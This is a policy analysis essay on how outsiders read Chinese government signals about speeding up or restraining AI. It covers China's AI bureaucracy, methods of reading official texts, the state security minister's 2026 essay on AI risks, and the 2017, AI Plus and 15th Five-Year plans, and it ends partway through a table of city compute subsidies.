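# Reading China's signals on speeding up and restraining AI, and what they mean for an AI race

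## What is in dispute, and who speaks for China on AI?

The United States and China are home to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Outside China, governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether the Chinese government is racing to build the most powerful systems first. Their choices about speed, safety and export controls depend partly on the answer.

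Chinese official statements support both speeding up AI and restraining it. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official documents, lists a plan for spreading AI through the software industry on September 2, 2026 and the third version of a national AI safety framework twelve days later. In his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Xi Jinping urged his audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" and asked for safeguards to keep AI "always under human control", according to the official transcript, *Full text* (Xi 2026). He also called for constant work on "measures to forestall loss of control", a line that opens *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a selection of Chinese warnings by MIRI, an American advocacy group. In November, officials of the state planning agency promised to deepen "AI Plus", the national programme for spreading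 AI use across the economy, through 2030, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). A month later, a senior government adviser rejected American calls for a slowdown, as Faisal (2026) reported in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. The party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, funds and regulates AI and warns of its dangers, but has not agreed to slow it.

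### Frontier, compute, AGI and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work to surpass them. A leading model can become ordinary within a year.

Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. In Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), a vice-minister of industry put China's total at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026; one EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations per second. That figure combines data centres across the country, so it doesn't show how many chips work together in one place, which matters a great deal for training a frontier model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that American companies have built clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

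Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and some people attach a forecast to the term. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic over whether China is racing for AGI. It used the label "AGI-pilled" only for people who think such systems are likely within years rather than decades. That belief would justify very large investments, but a government can also spend heavily on AI without holding it.

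Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Since September 2026 the White House has also used the word for AI in general, so in an official American text it may refer only to current systems.

### Acceleration and restraint

A government can accelerate frontier AI by backing the research and compute that produce more capable models. It can also accelerate diffusion, the spread of existing AI through industry, government and daily life. Most Chinese restraint takes the form of rules. Some are content control, which limits what AI systems may say or spread to protect political and social order. Others are safety regulation, which limits how people build or use AI to prevent accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Pace restraint, which would go further than either, means deliberately slowing the development of more capable systems.

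People often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. The search company Baidu had a demonstration version of its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for a licence to open it to the general public. This delay came from content control and applied only to the chatbot's release. Baidu could still train a stronger one in the meantime, so the delay is not evidence of pace restraint, though ChinaTalk's sceptic counts it as a sign that China is not racing.

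Frontier development and diffusion are harder to separate. Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that the party-state treats frontier breakthroughs and diffusion as inseparable, each strengthening the other. That may well describe how officials think, and sales of ordinary AI services can help pay for research. But the two require different purchases. A frontier programme needs very large concentrations of compute, while a hospital or factory can run a model that someone else has trained.

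### Who can decide

Authority comes from the party, whose top body is the Politburo Standing Committee, made up of Xi and six others. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* ranks Premier Li Qiang second and Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang sixth. The wider Politburo has about two dozen members. Positions that Xi or the Politburo takes bind everyone below them but are usually broad. Xi and the Politburo want AI to bring growth and independence from foreign technology without weakening the party's control.

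The State Council, China's cabinet, turns broad aims into national plans. Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the most detailed public map of this bureaucracy, traces the 2017 national AI plan and the 2025 AI Plus plan to the State Council. Ministries and agencies one level down write almost all the binding regulations, with direction and approval from the bodies above them.

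Party commissions also stand above the ministries. The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the party created in 2023, took over strategic planning and policy-setting from the science ministry, according to The Star's *Mystery around China's new science and tech body a sign of secrecy* (2023). Analysts expected it to coordinate the military as well as party and government departments. The science ministry now serves as the commission's office, and the internet regulator is likewise the office of a cyberspace commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff.

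The interests of the main ministries and agencies follow largely from their jobs, which Sheehan describes.

| Body | Job in AI policy | What it mainly wants from AI |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency | Coordinates AI policy across ministries, leads AI Plus, plans compute | Economic growth and wide adoption |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes industrial uses, sets standards, supports testing | Better factories and a strong domestic industry |
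| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules, registers and tests models | Political control of content and, increasingly, protection from other AI risks |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on science, plans and funds research | Breakthroughs in technologies where China depends on others |
| Ministry of Commerce | Handles export controls | A say over which technologies leave China |
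| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads AI diplomacy | Influence over international rules |
| Ministry of State Security | Runs foreign intelligence, helps to test for cyber weaknesses | Protection from spying and subversion, and an edge over rival powers |

Ministries of equal rank cannot give one another orders, so they issue many important documents jointly. Eight bodies, including the internet regulator (the CAC), signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued a policy on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The research firm Trivium China summarized the policy as accelerating development and strengthening security at the same time. According to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy since 2017, the order of signatures on a major regulation is one measure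 of influence. The NDRC signed the 2023 rules for generative AI, which produces text and images, second, after the CAC and before five other bodies.

The Chinese officials who meet foreigners often don't make the decisions. The foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation to the 2024 talks with the United States on AI, but it writes none of the domestic rules. Sheehan repeatedly finds that people who have dealt with Americans tend to lack power inside the system, and that those with power have little experience of foreigners or little wish to meet them.

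### Local governments, media, advisers and companies

*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) disputes the common picture of Chinese AI policy as a top-down design that leaves others little room to act. The behaviour of local governments supports this doubt. They answer to the centre, but they also compete with one another for investment and for the centre's approval. Liaoning, a province of heavy industry, responded to AI Plus with a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. According to a Jamestown Foundation article on scepticism among Chinese elites, the party secretary of Guangxi declared that the region "cannot be absent" from AI, despite its small part in the field. The article also describes duplicated projects and waste. Provinces also impose restrictions. Officials in Zhejiang reportedly screen investors before they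 can meet the leadership of DeepSeek, the company whose R1 model brought China close to the American frontier in early 2025. A provincial target or restriction is therefore weak evidence of what Xi wants.

State media publish the leadership's words but have no power to make policy. When Xinhua, the state news agency, reports on a Politburo meeting, it publishes the account the leadership has chosen to give. A signed article in the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, carries less authority, even when its author has briefed Xi.

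Gao Wen, who told the Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "development is paramount", directs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. Kanchwala (2026) covered the forum under the headline *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, but the speakers were experts who could not commit the government. Other advisers lean toward restraint. Jiang Xiaojuan, who heads an expert committee on data and once held a senior State Council post, wants careful scrutiny of AI that merely replaces workers. Ji Siqi reported her remarks in March 2026 alongside calls from government advisers for official "red lines". Experts can still influence policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits a group of them, long worried about catastrophic risks, with the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other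 countries' AI safety institutes.

Companies choose what to build within the limits the party-state sets. They all want capital, chips and customers, but they differ over the goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", while Baidu's Robin Li has said today's most powerful AI is far from AGI. Companies can lobby the government but cannot bind it. Liang's ambition is good evidence of DeepSeek's aims but not of the Politburo's.

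### What outsiders cannot see

The leadership does not publish its deliberations. The fullest public account of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI was a Xinhua report, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the session. In a later *Forum* on the July 2026 speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that outsiders had seen only summaries of Xi's richest earlier remarks on AI.

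Even the membership of powerful bodies can stay secret. According to the South China Morning Post, the first public sign of the Central Science and Technology Commission's work was a July 2023 post on the science ministry's website, which mentioned the commission's first meeting and went unnoticed until state media picked it up. The post named no members. The public learned that Ding led the commission only in June 2024, fifteen months after its creation, from a Xinhua report covered in the South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. The leadership apparently gave the NDRC a coordinating role after ChatGPT appeared, but that role has never been public. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair runs a working group across ministries but cannot confirm it.

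Money is almost as hard to follow. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years, through loans, equity, bonds, insurance and leasing. The programme covers chips, data and algorithms, but also robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing. ChinaTalk's believer and sceptic, who disagree about nearly everything else, both accept that outsiders don't know how the bank will divide the money. Without a published breakdown, the announcement does not show whether the state is paying for the frontier or for diffusion.

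Officials also write many of these texts for other officials, who know what the phrases require them to do, while foreigners read them in translation. The Carnegie Endowment describes the early AI Plus as a "policy meme", a rallying cry that helped people across the system mobilise resources but did not divide tasks among ministries. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Arcesati explains that "controllable", a common term in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Specialists have methods for reading such language but still reach different conclusions. The researcher Kristy Loke concluded from a Xinhua report of April 2025 that China thinks it can win through adoption rather than a race to AGI, while Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read the same report and wrote "game on for AI supremacy".

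### Disagreement without a decision

When one ministry promotes AI and another restricts it, the leadership may not have chosen between them. Its standing formula avoids the choice by including both development and security. *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, which Chen Yixin (2026) published in the party's theory journal as minister of state security, calls them "the two wings of a single body" and treats each as an absolute imperative. The planning agency can cite development and the internet regulator can cite security, and both are following the party line. Budgets and careers depend partly on which agency leads on a policy, so each has reason to press its own side until somebody above them intervenes.

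The 2023 rules on generative AI followed this course. In April the CAC published a draft that required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard no developer could meet. Chinese scholars published objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The version that the CAC, the NDRC and others issued in July was much softer, which showed that the April draft did not represent a decision by the leadership to put control ahead of development.

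Some contests between agencies end in a visible choice by the leadership. In 2023 it created a National Data Administration under the NDRC to put data to economic use, and gave it some of the CAC's powers over data. The new agency's first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan reads as a possible compromise between the CAC and the NDRC.

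## How do outsiders read a closed government, and how reliable are they?

Sheehan could not watch the CAC and the NDRC bargain over data policy, so he inferred a compromise from an appointment. Much of what foreigners believe about Chinese AI policy rests on inferences like this one. A signal here is any statement or action from which an outsider infers what a government intends, whether or not it was meant to inform. Analysts use several methods to read signals, and each misses something that the others may catch.

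### Rank and wording

Analysts usually start with who issued a document and whether anyone has to obey it. Laws passed by the national legislature bind most strongly, followed by State Council regulations and then ministry rules. Plans, opinions, standards and guidelines carry political weight but usually no legal penalty, and speeches and articles have no legal force. This ranking helps analysts avoid mistaking guidance for law. For example, the AI safety framework of September 2026 lists loss of control as a core risk but is only guidance, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. By contrast, AI services open to the public must pass a government security review and register before launch. The Carnegie Endowment took the framework's previous version, from 2025, as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers understand AI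 risks, which makes it good evidence of their views but weak evidence of what companies have to do.

Legal rank and political rank can differ. At a Politburo study session, an expert lectures the leaders on a chosen topic. The session produces no rule, but CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy texts, regards the choice of topic as a possible sign of the leaders' priorities. Neither legal nor political rank shows whether officials enforce what they have written.

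Observers also look for policy changes in official wording. They treat the appearance, change or absence of a standard official phrase, called a fixed formulation (*tifa* in Chinese), as evidence of policy. Lower officials repeat the leadership's phrases closely, so a new one from the top matters. A recent example is "loss of control". Xi raised it in January 2026 at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general, then applied it to AI in a public speech in July. In DigiChina's forum on that speech, Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of the risk for AI specifically. Other officials can now use the phrase safely, but it is less clear what Xi expects to go out of control. Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

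More emphasis on a phrase can be a sign of trouble. China's five-year plan of 2021 had one line about making companies the main force in innovation. The plan for 2026 to 2030 has a whole chapter on the idea. Ben Murphy, a translator writing in DigiChina's forum on the plan, reads the added emphasis as a tacit admission that the problem has got worse.

### Drafts, money and appointments

Comparing a draft with the final text shows which provisions met resistance. The clearest example in this field is the CAC's softening of its generative AI rules in 2023. The comparison does not show who resisted or what they offered in return, and outsiders know about the companies' lobbying only because people told them. The method also works only when a ministry publishes a draft for comment, which the Politburo does not do for its decisions.

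Spending is harder to fake than words, because a government with other aims would not want to pay for it. But Chinese funding totals are often too broad to interpret. Triolo notes in the same DigiChina forum that loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. That figure covers every kind of technology, so it has the same weakness as the Bank of China's trillion-yuan programme.

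Procurement notices are narrower and more useful. A tender names a buyer and describes what it wants, sometimes with a price. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used about 350 AI-related contracts from 2020 to work out what the Chinese military was buying. Such records omit secret purchases, and a contract does not show that the product worked.

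Appointments can show which agency has gained influence, as with the National Data Administration. But outsiders may learn of them very late, as with the head of the Central Science and Technology Commission.

### Counting words by machine

Writing in DigiChina, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the new five-year plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. This is decent evidence that AI has moved up the agenda. It is little evidence of whether Beijing wants to speed AI up or restrain it, since a sentence about controlling AI counts the same as one about accelerating it. Part of the rise is also due to timing, because the earlier plan came out before ChatGPT, when most governments wrote less about AI.

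The Policy Change Index, which Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong published in 2018, is a more ambitious use of machines. It relies on the special position of the *People's Daily*, whose editors put on the front page what the party wants people to notice. For each quarter, Chan and Zhong trained a neural network on the previous five years of the newspaper to predict which articles had run on the front page. They then tested it on articles from the new quarter. If the editors' priorities have stayed the same, the network should do about as well on the new articles as on older ones held back from its training. A large gap suggests that the priorities have changed. The index is the size of the gap:

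PCI = | F1 on held-back articles from the past five years − F1 on articles from the new quarter |

F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that falls when the network misses front-page articles or wrongly labels other articles as front-page. If the network scored 0.7 on the older articles and 0.5 on the new ones, the index would be 0.2.

Chan and Zhong calculated the index for 1951 to 2018 and found that it would have given warning of the Great Leap Forward in 1958 and the economic reforms that began in 1978. In this retrospective test, they already knew when the major changes had happened, which makes it easier to find a meaning for each peak. A high value shows only that something changed, and someone still has to read the articles the network misjudged to find out what. Because the index covers all policy at once, a change in AI policy alone could easily go undetected.

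### Interviews, dialogues and translators

Interviews can supply information that nobody publishes, such as the NDRC working group that Sheehan heard about but could not confirm. Unofficial dialogues between experts serve a similar purpose. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, dates the center's work on AI with Brookings to October 2019. In such meetings, experts can try out ideas that officials are not ready to raise. Foreign participants learn how people near the government reason, but they often can't tell a personal opinion from a message that someone wanted delivered. The people they meet are also a selected group and, as Sheehan found, are seldom the ones with power.

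Most foreigners depend on a few organisations to follow AI in China. DigiChina, based at Stanford University, translates laws and policy documents and gathers specialists' comments on them. CSET, at Georgetown University, publishes translations alongside its own data-driven reports. Carnegie's China AI Initiative combines Chinese-language sources with fieldwork. Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, follows Chinese safety research and policy, and ChinaTalk translates interviews with company founders as well as official texts. These groups do careful work, but they have to choose what to translate, and their choices shape what everyone else sees. A mistake in one widely used translation can also turn up in many later analyses that look independent.

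Readers who don't know Chinese can now use AI to get a full translation quickly, but they still need someone to tell them which phrases are new. When the newsletter Sinocism published Chen's April 2026 essay in English, for example, it credited the translation to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

### The state security minister's essay

On September 13, 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI that drew wide coverage abroad. Translation blogger David Cowhig published an English version the same day (Cowhig, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). The business news outlet Caixin introduced the Chinese text as part of carrying out the five-year plan's national security reforms (财新网, *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理*, 2026).

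Chen is minister and party secretary of his ministry, which runs China's intelligence service and secret police, but he is not on the Politburo. His job is to look for spies and subversion, so one would expect him to list threats. He published in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the CAC manages and whose likely readers are officials who work on the internet and cybersecurity. An article there ranks well below a regulation or a speech by Xi, and the magazine is less prominent than the party's theory journal, where Chen had published in April.

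The essay appeared the day before the CAC opened National Cybersecurity Week and released its new framework there, which explains the date. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Chen had also written for the magazine the previous September. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a slower pace of AI development the day before the 2026 essay appeared. Bloomberg's report, carried in Business Standard as *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), found no sign of coordinated timing and no mention of the American calls in the essay.

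Chen opens with fixed phrases, quoting Xi's instruction to advance AI research, industry and applications, improve regulation, and keep "the initiative" in both development and governance. He then sets out eight aspects of Xi's thinking. In Cowhig's translation, the first two are AI's place as a strategic industry and the need to mobilise national resources in pursuit of self-reliance. Chen describes innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement". None of this is new, and an official in his position could hardly leave it out, but it does show that he gives his warnings within a policy of developing AI quickly.

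The finance portal JRJ reproduced the six risks in Chinese, in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). The table gives them in Chen's order.

| Area | What Chen warns of | Main source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, bot accounts and mass-produced rumours | "Hostile forces" |
| Cybersecurity | Automated discovery of software flaws, with two American models as examples | Foreign states and organisations |
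| Secrets | AI-assisted spying, Chinese users feeding data to foreign AI, insecure open-source agents | Foreign intelligence agencies, careless users |
| Technology | Export controls, monopolised standards, closed ecosystems | Countries ahead in AI |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, bias, unclear liability, laws that lag behind | The technology and its users |
| Warfare | AI in intelligence, targeting and decisions, as in the US-Israeli conflict with Iran | Rival militaries |

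In most of these, the harm comes from an opponent who uses AI or withholds it. Only the fifth is mainly about AI going wrong in ordinary use. The list does not include an AI system that escapes human control.

Much of the list is also old. An earlier essay by Chen for the CAC's journal, which Liu covered in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*, already warned of cyberattacks, data leaks and AI-driven "cognitive warfare". Cai reported on another ministry article that named ChatGPT and listed data leaks, cyberattacks and effects on the economy and the military. The point about Iran appeared in Chen's April essay, as Trivium China (2026) noted at the time. The clearest additions in September are more specific. Chen says Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a new stage in hacking, and he warns that outsiders could take over the open-source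 agents that became popular in China in early 2026.

China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development and use. He also wants more research on the technologies underlying AI, including chips and software. These are recommendations to other ministries, not orders. None of them would slow the development of more capable systems, and the additional research would speed it up.

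The essay therefore suggests that the Ministry of State Security sees AI mainly as something opponents can use against China, takes the hacking ability of American models seriously, and wants tighter supervision and stronger domestic technology. It is not evidence that the leadership wants to slow down, nor is it a reply to Amodei.

Chen's silence on loss of control also does not show that Chinese officials dismiss it. Twelve days earlier, Wang Lihong, a CAC official, had given reporters a different list, of five risks, according to *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), from the technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost). The second was that leaps in model capability were bringing "extreme" loss of control into view. Both lists include misuse and American technological dominance, and their differences reflect the different jobs of Chen's spy agency and Wang's internet regulator.

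### How readings go wrong

Some mistakes begin in translation. In Chinese, each of Chen's six headings starts with a matching adverb (systemically, disruptively, on a large scale, monopolistically, structurally, fundamentally), a common stylistic device in official prose. Martin's article quotes "disruptive upgrade" in English without the other headings, which makes it sound like a specific judgment about hacking.

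The word *anquan* causes more serious trouble because it can mean either "security" or "safety". European Values, a Czech think tank, says that "AI safety" in China refers to the security of the regime, not the protection of users. That is probably the main meaning for Chen, but China also protects individuals by banning AI avatars made in a person's likeness without consent. Translating *anquan* as "safety" everywhere causes the opposite error, because a spy chief talking about state security can then sound like an American AI researcher. Readers can overread the Chinese term for AGI in the same way, since it can also mean general-purpose AI.

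Official statements are easy to quote selectively because many of their sentences pair two aims. After Xi's July speech, Xinhua's reporters explained his wish that AI, like a fine horse, should run both fast and steadily (魏, 周 and colleagues, 2026, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之二*). They added that making AI trustworthy did not mean putting it in shackles. An accurate quotation can therefore support the view that China is racing ("fast") or the opposite view ("steadily", or the passages on human control).

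Writers also attribute one speaker's views to the Chinese state, as Kanchwala's headline did. Bloomberg's report described Chen's essay as an account of how "China" assesses AI's dangers. Chinese experts sometimes encourage the habit. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua telling the news agency AFP that "China is concerned" that security may become a tool to restrict its technology. Sun may well be right about official opinion, but he was describing it as a scholar, not speaking as an official.

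Many of these errors come from assuming that a government thinks as one person. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) treats the minister's essay and the rejection of a slowdown as one act by "Beijing". This suggests a considered position that weighs danger against speed, but Chen's essay doesn't weigh the two. The leadership may still hold that position, but showing that it does would require other evidence.

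### Narrowing access to Chinese sources

Checking official statements against other records has become harder. In March 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, told foreign universities that from April 1 it would suspend their access to some collections, including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Foreign users of Wind, a major financial data service, also lost access to some company records. In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies based on public Chinese data, including CSET's, had helped prompt the restrictions.

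Dissertations and conference papers can show which laboratories work on a problem, who they work with, and sometimes what equipment they use. Company records show who owns a supplier. When researchers lose access to these sources, they rely on copies they saved earlier, visits to China, or colleagues who still have access, and others find their work harder to check. Nobody knows how many findings have been lost this way.

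The losses are also uneven, because the records that have closed are the ones officials did not write for an audience. Texts meant for publicity are usually free to read within hours, as Chen's essay was on WeChat and several news sites. A larger share of what outsiders can read is therefore what the party-state wants them to read, and this should lower their confidence even when the number of available documents goes up.

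### The record before and after DeepSeek

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated Chinese AI. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee argued that China's data and entrepreneurs would soon help it match or overtake the United States. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 then showed that American companies were well ahead in language models, and opinion swung the other way. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that Chinese models lagged and relied heavily on American research. In April 2024 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said China was about two years behind. A month later Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, estimated the gap at two or three years, but by November he had publicly changed his mind.

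On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, first shown only four months earlier, on tests of mathematics and coding. A week after the release, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

There was public evidence of DeepSeek's ability before R1 surprised people. The company had started a price war among Chinese companies in May 2024 with an earlier model. It previewed its reasoning model in November and published a detailed technical report on the model underneath R1 in December. ChinaTalk had translated a long interview with Liang Wenfeng that autumn. A small group of specialists knew that the company was good, but most investors and politicians had not been paying attention, and many of them assumed that export controls on chips would keep Chinese companies far behind.

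Better reading of official documents would not have helped much, because DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, not a state programme, and the methods described above are designed for reading governments. The episode is therefore a poor test of whether outsiders understand the Politburo, but it does show that they estimated Chinese capability badly. It also weakens any argument that China lacks ambition because its results lag.

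Nobody has published a systematic score of how often outside readings of Chinese AI policy turn out right. After the Second World War, the political scientist Alexander George scored similar readings of Nazi Germany by comparing what American analysts had inferred from its propaganda with captured German documents. He found that most of the inferences he could check were correct. Analysts of China have no captured archive to check against, and they seldom make forecasts with a date and an observable result. Loke and Triolo, for example, read one Xinhua report in opposite ways, and neither named an event that would show who was right. Predictions on smaller questions, such as whether the CAC will soften a draft or when a ministry will issue a rule, could be scored within months. A record of those scores would at least show which analysts deserve more trust on the larger questions.

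## What has Beijing done to speed AI up?

Unlike most foreign predictions about Chinese AI, China's own plans contain dates and numbers, so outsiders can check parts of them. The central government usually sets goals without setting a budget, and ministries, provinces, cities and state banks then supply the programmes and most of the money. As a result, Beijing's goals are much easier to identify than the amount spent on them.

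### The 2017 plan

The State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. The plan is available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). By 2020, China would keep pace with the leading countries and its core AI industry would pass 150 billion yuan. By 2025, it would lead in some technologies and the industry would pass 400 billion yuan. By 2030, it would be "the world's primary AI innovation center" and the industry would pass 1 trillion yuan. The State Council required the science ministry to run an office to carry out the plan. It named no new budget, but told officials to draw on existing finances and let the market allocate most resources.

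The plan worked mainly by redirecting money the state was already investing. Government venture capital funds had existed since 2005, and officials created an average of 238 new ones a year between 2013 and 2018, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The plan directed these funds toward AI, including in inland provinces where there was little private investment. MIIT added measurable short-term goals in an action plan for 2018 to 2020, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation*. Provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies to companies.

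It is hard to say how much difference this made. China's share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, but the plan came out halfway through that year. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich 2018) points out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

The industry goals turned out to be easy to meet. An MIIT official, Wei Wei, put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), which is three times the goal for 2025 and already above the goal for 2030. But the total depends on which companies officials count as AI companies. A large industry can also trail in the most important technology, as China's did in language models when ChatGPT appeared.

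The 2017 plan promoted both research and use. Its research programme covered brain-inspired computing, swarm intelligence and several other approaches, because nobody in government knew that large language models would become the leading approach. The plan is good evidence that Beijing wanted to lead the world in AI, but it gives little indication of how much Beijing would later spend on the kind of system now at the frontier.

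### AI Plus

In August 2025 the State Council sent the AI Plus policy to every province and ministry. It covers six areas: science, industry, consumption, people's welfare, government and international cooperation. The NDRC coordinates the policy, and each region and department has to adapt it to its own conditions. The State Council again gave no total spending figure, but it asked for more fiscal support, long-term investment and government purchasing.

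Foreign accounts often misstate the policy's two headline targets. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay on Chinese industrial policy, describes them as 70 percent integration of AI with the six areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The official text, translated in CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), applies those percentages to the uptake of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents". So does the English summary on the government's website, China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025). Smart terminals include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home devices and wearables. A household that replaces an old phone could help to meet the target, even if no hospital or factory changes how it works. The State Council did not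 specify whether the percentages are shares of people, companies or devices sold, which makes it easier for officials to claim success.

In December 2026 Xinhua reported an NDRC estimate that AI's penetration rate in "key industries" had passed 80 percent. This figure measures industries, while the 2027 target covers devices and agents, so it does not show that the target was met a year early. Penetration is also undefined, so a company with one chatbot may count the same as one that has rebuilt its production line.

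Ministries have turned AI Plus into plans for particular sectors. In manufacturing, MIIT and its partner agencies want three to five general-purpose models in deep use by 2027 and 1,000 companies to serve as benchmarks for others. A software plan calls for AI development platforms to be running in more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). The government has also set up more than 30 national pilot bases, where companies can try out AI before they pay for it at full scale. Inspur, a computing company, is building one in Jinan for industrial software and plans 20 demonstration projects there.

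AI Plus is mostly about diffusion, but the State Council also called for new model designs, more efficient training, better AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, all of which would help frontier developers. It set no numerical targets for these, so an official who must show results by 2027 has more reason to promote AI phones than to back a risky new model design.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

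China's legislature approved the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 on March 12, 2026, after the party's Central Committee had endorsed it. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes the plan as a framework for other economic, technology and trade policies. The plan discusses AI throughout, with long passages on compute, algorithms and data and a separate list of AI Plus tasks.

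Beijing uses its most urgent language for supplies that foreigners could cut off, not for AI models. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that China was promising "extraordinary measures" in AI, quantum technology and other frontier fields. But in the full translation, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the corresponding phrase is "unconventional measures", and it applies to integrated circuits, which matter a great deal to AI, and to machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI comes in the next section, where the government promises to strengthen its "strategic technology deployment".

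None of the plan's 20 main indicators measures AI. The closest are growth in research spending of more than 7 percent a year and a rise in core digital industries from 10.5 to 12.5 percent of GDP. Both are "anticipatory", meaning the government tries to create favourable conditions for reaching them. Eight other indicators, including those for carbon emissions and grain, are binding, and Beijing assigns responsibility for meeting them. A provincial leader can therefore miss an AI goal without missing a binding national target.

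The five-year plan is more cautious than AI Plus about very large computing clusters. AI Plus, issued by the State Council in 2025, called for faster engineering work on them, while the 2026 plan calls for feasibility studies on building them. The change may reflect worry about waste rather than doubts about large models. Either way, the plan does not commit Beijing to building the kind of site a state frontier programme would probably need.

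### From a central target to local action

Once Beijing has set a goal, provinces write their own plans, which the NDRC checks against the national plan. Chongqing, for example, has published a five-year AI plan that emphasises robots and agents for particular industries. Provincial and city officials win promotion by producing visible results in the sectors Beijing favours, and they have to do so before they move to their next post. They copy programmes that seem to work elsewhere and try to outdo one another.

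For example, the NDRC encouraged compute vouchers in December 2023, and many cities now use them to pay part of a company's cost of renting compute. American Affairs collected the rates in four cities.

| City | Share of compute costs the city pays |
|---|---|
| Beijing | 40 percent for Chinese-made compute, 30 percent for foreign |
| Shanghai | Up to 80 percent of training fees |
| Hangzhou | Up to 60 percent |
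| Shenzhen | 50 percent for established firms, up to 60 percent for start-ups |

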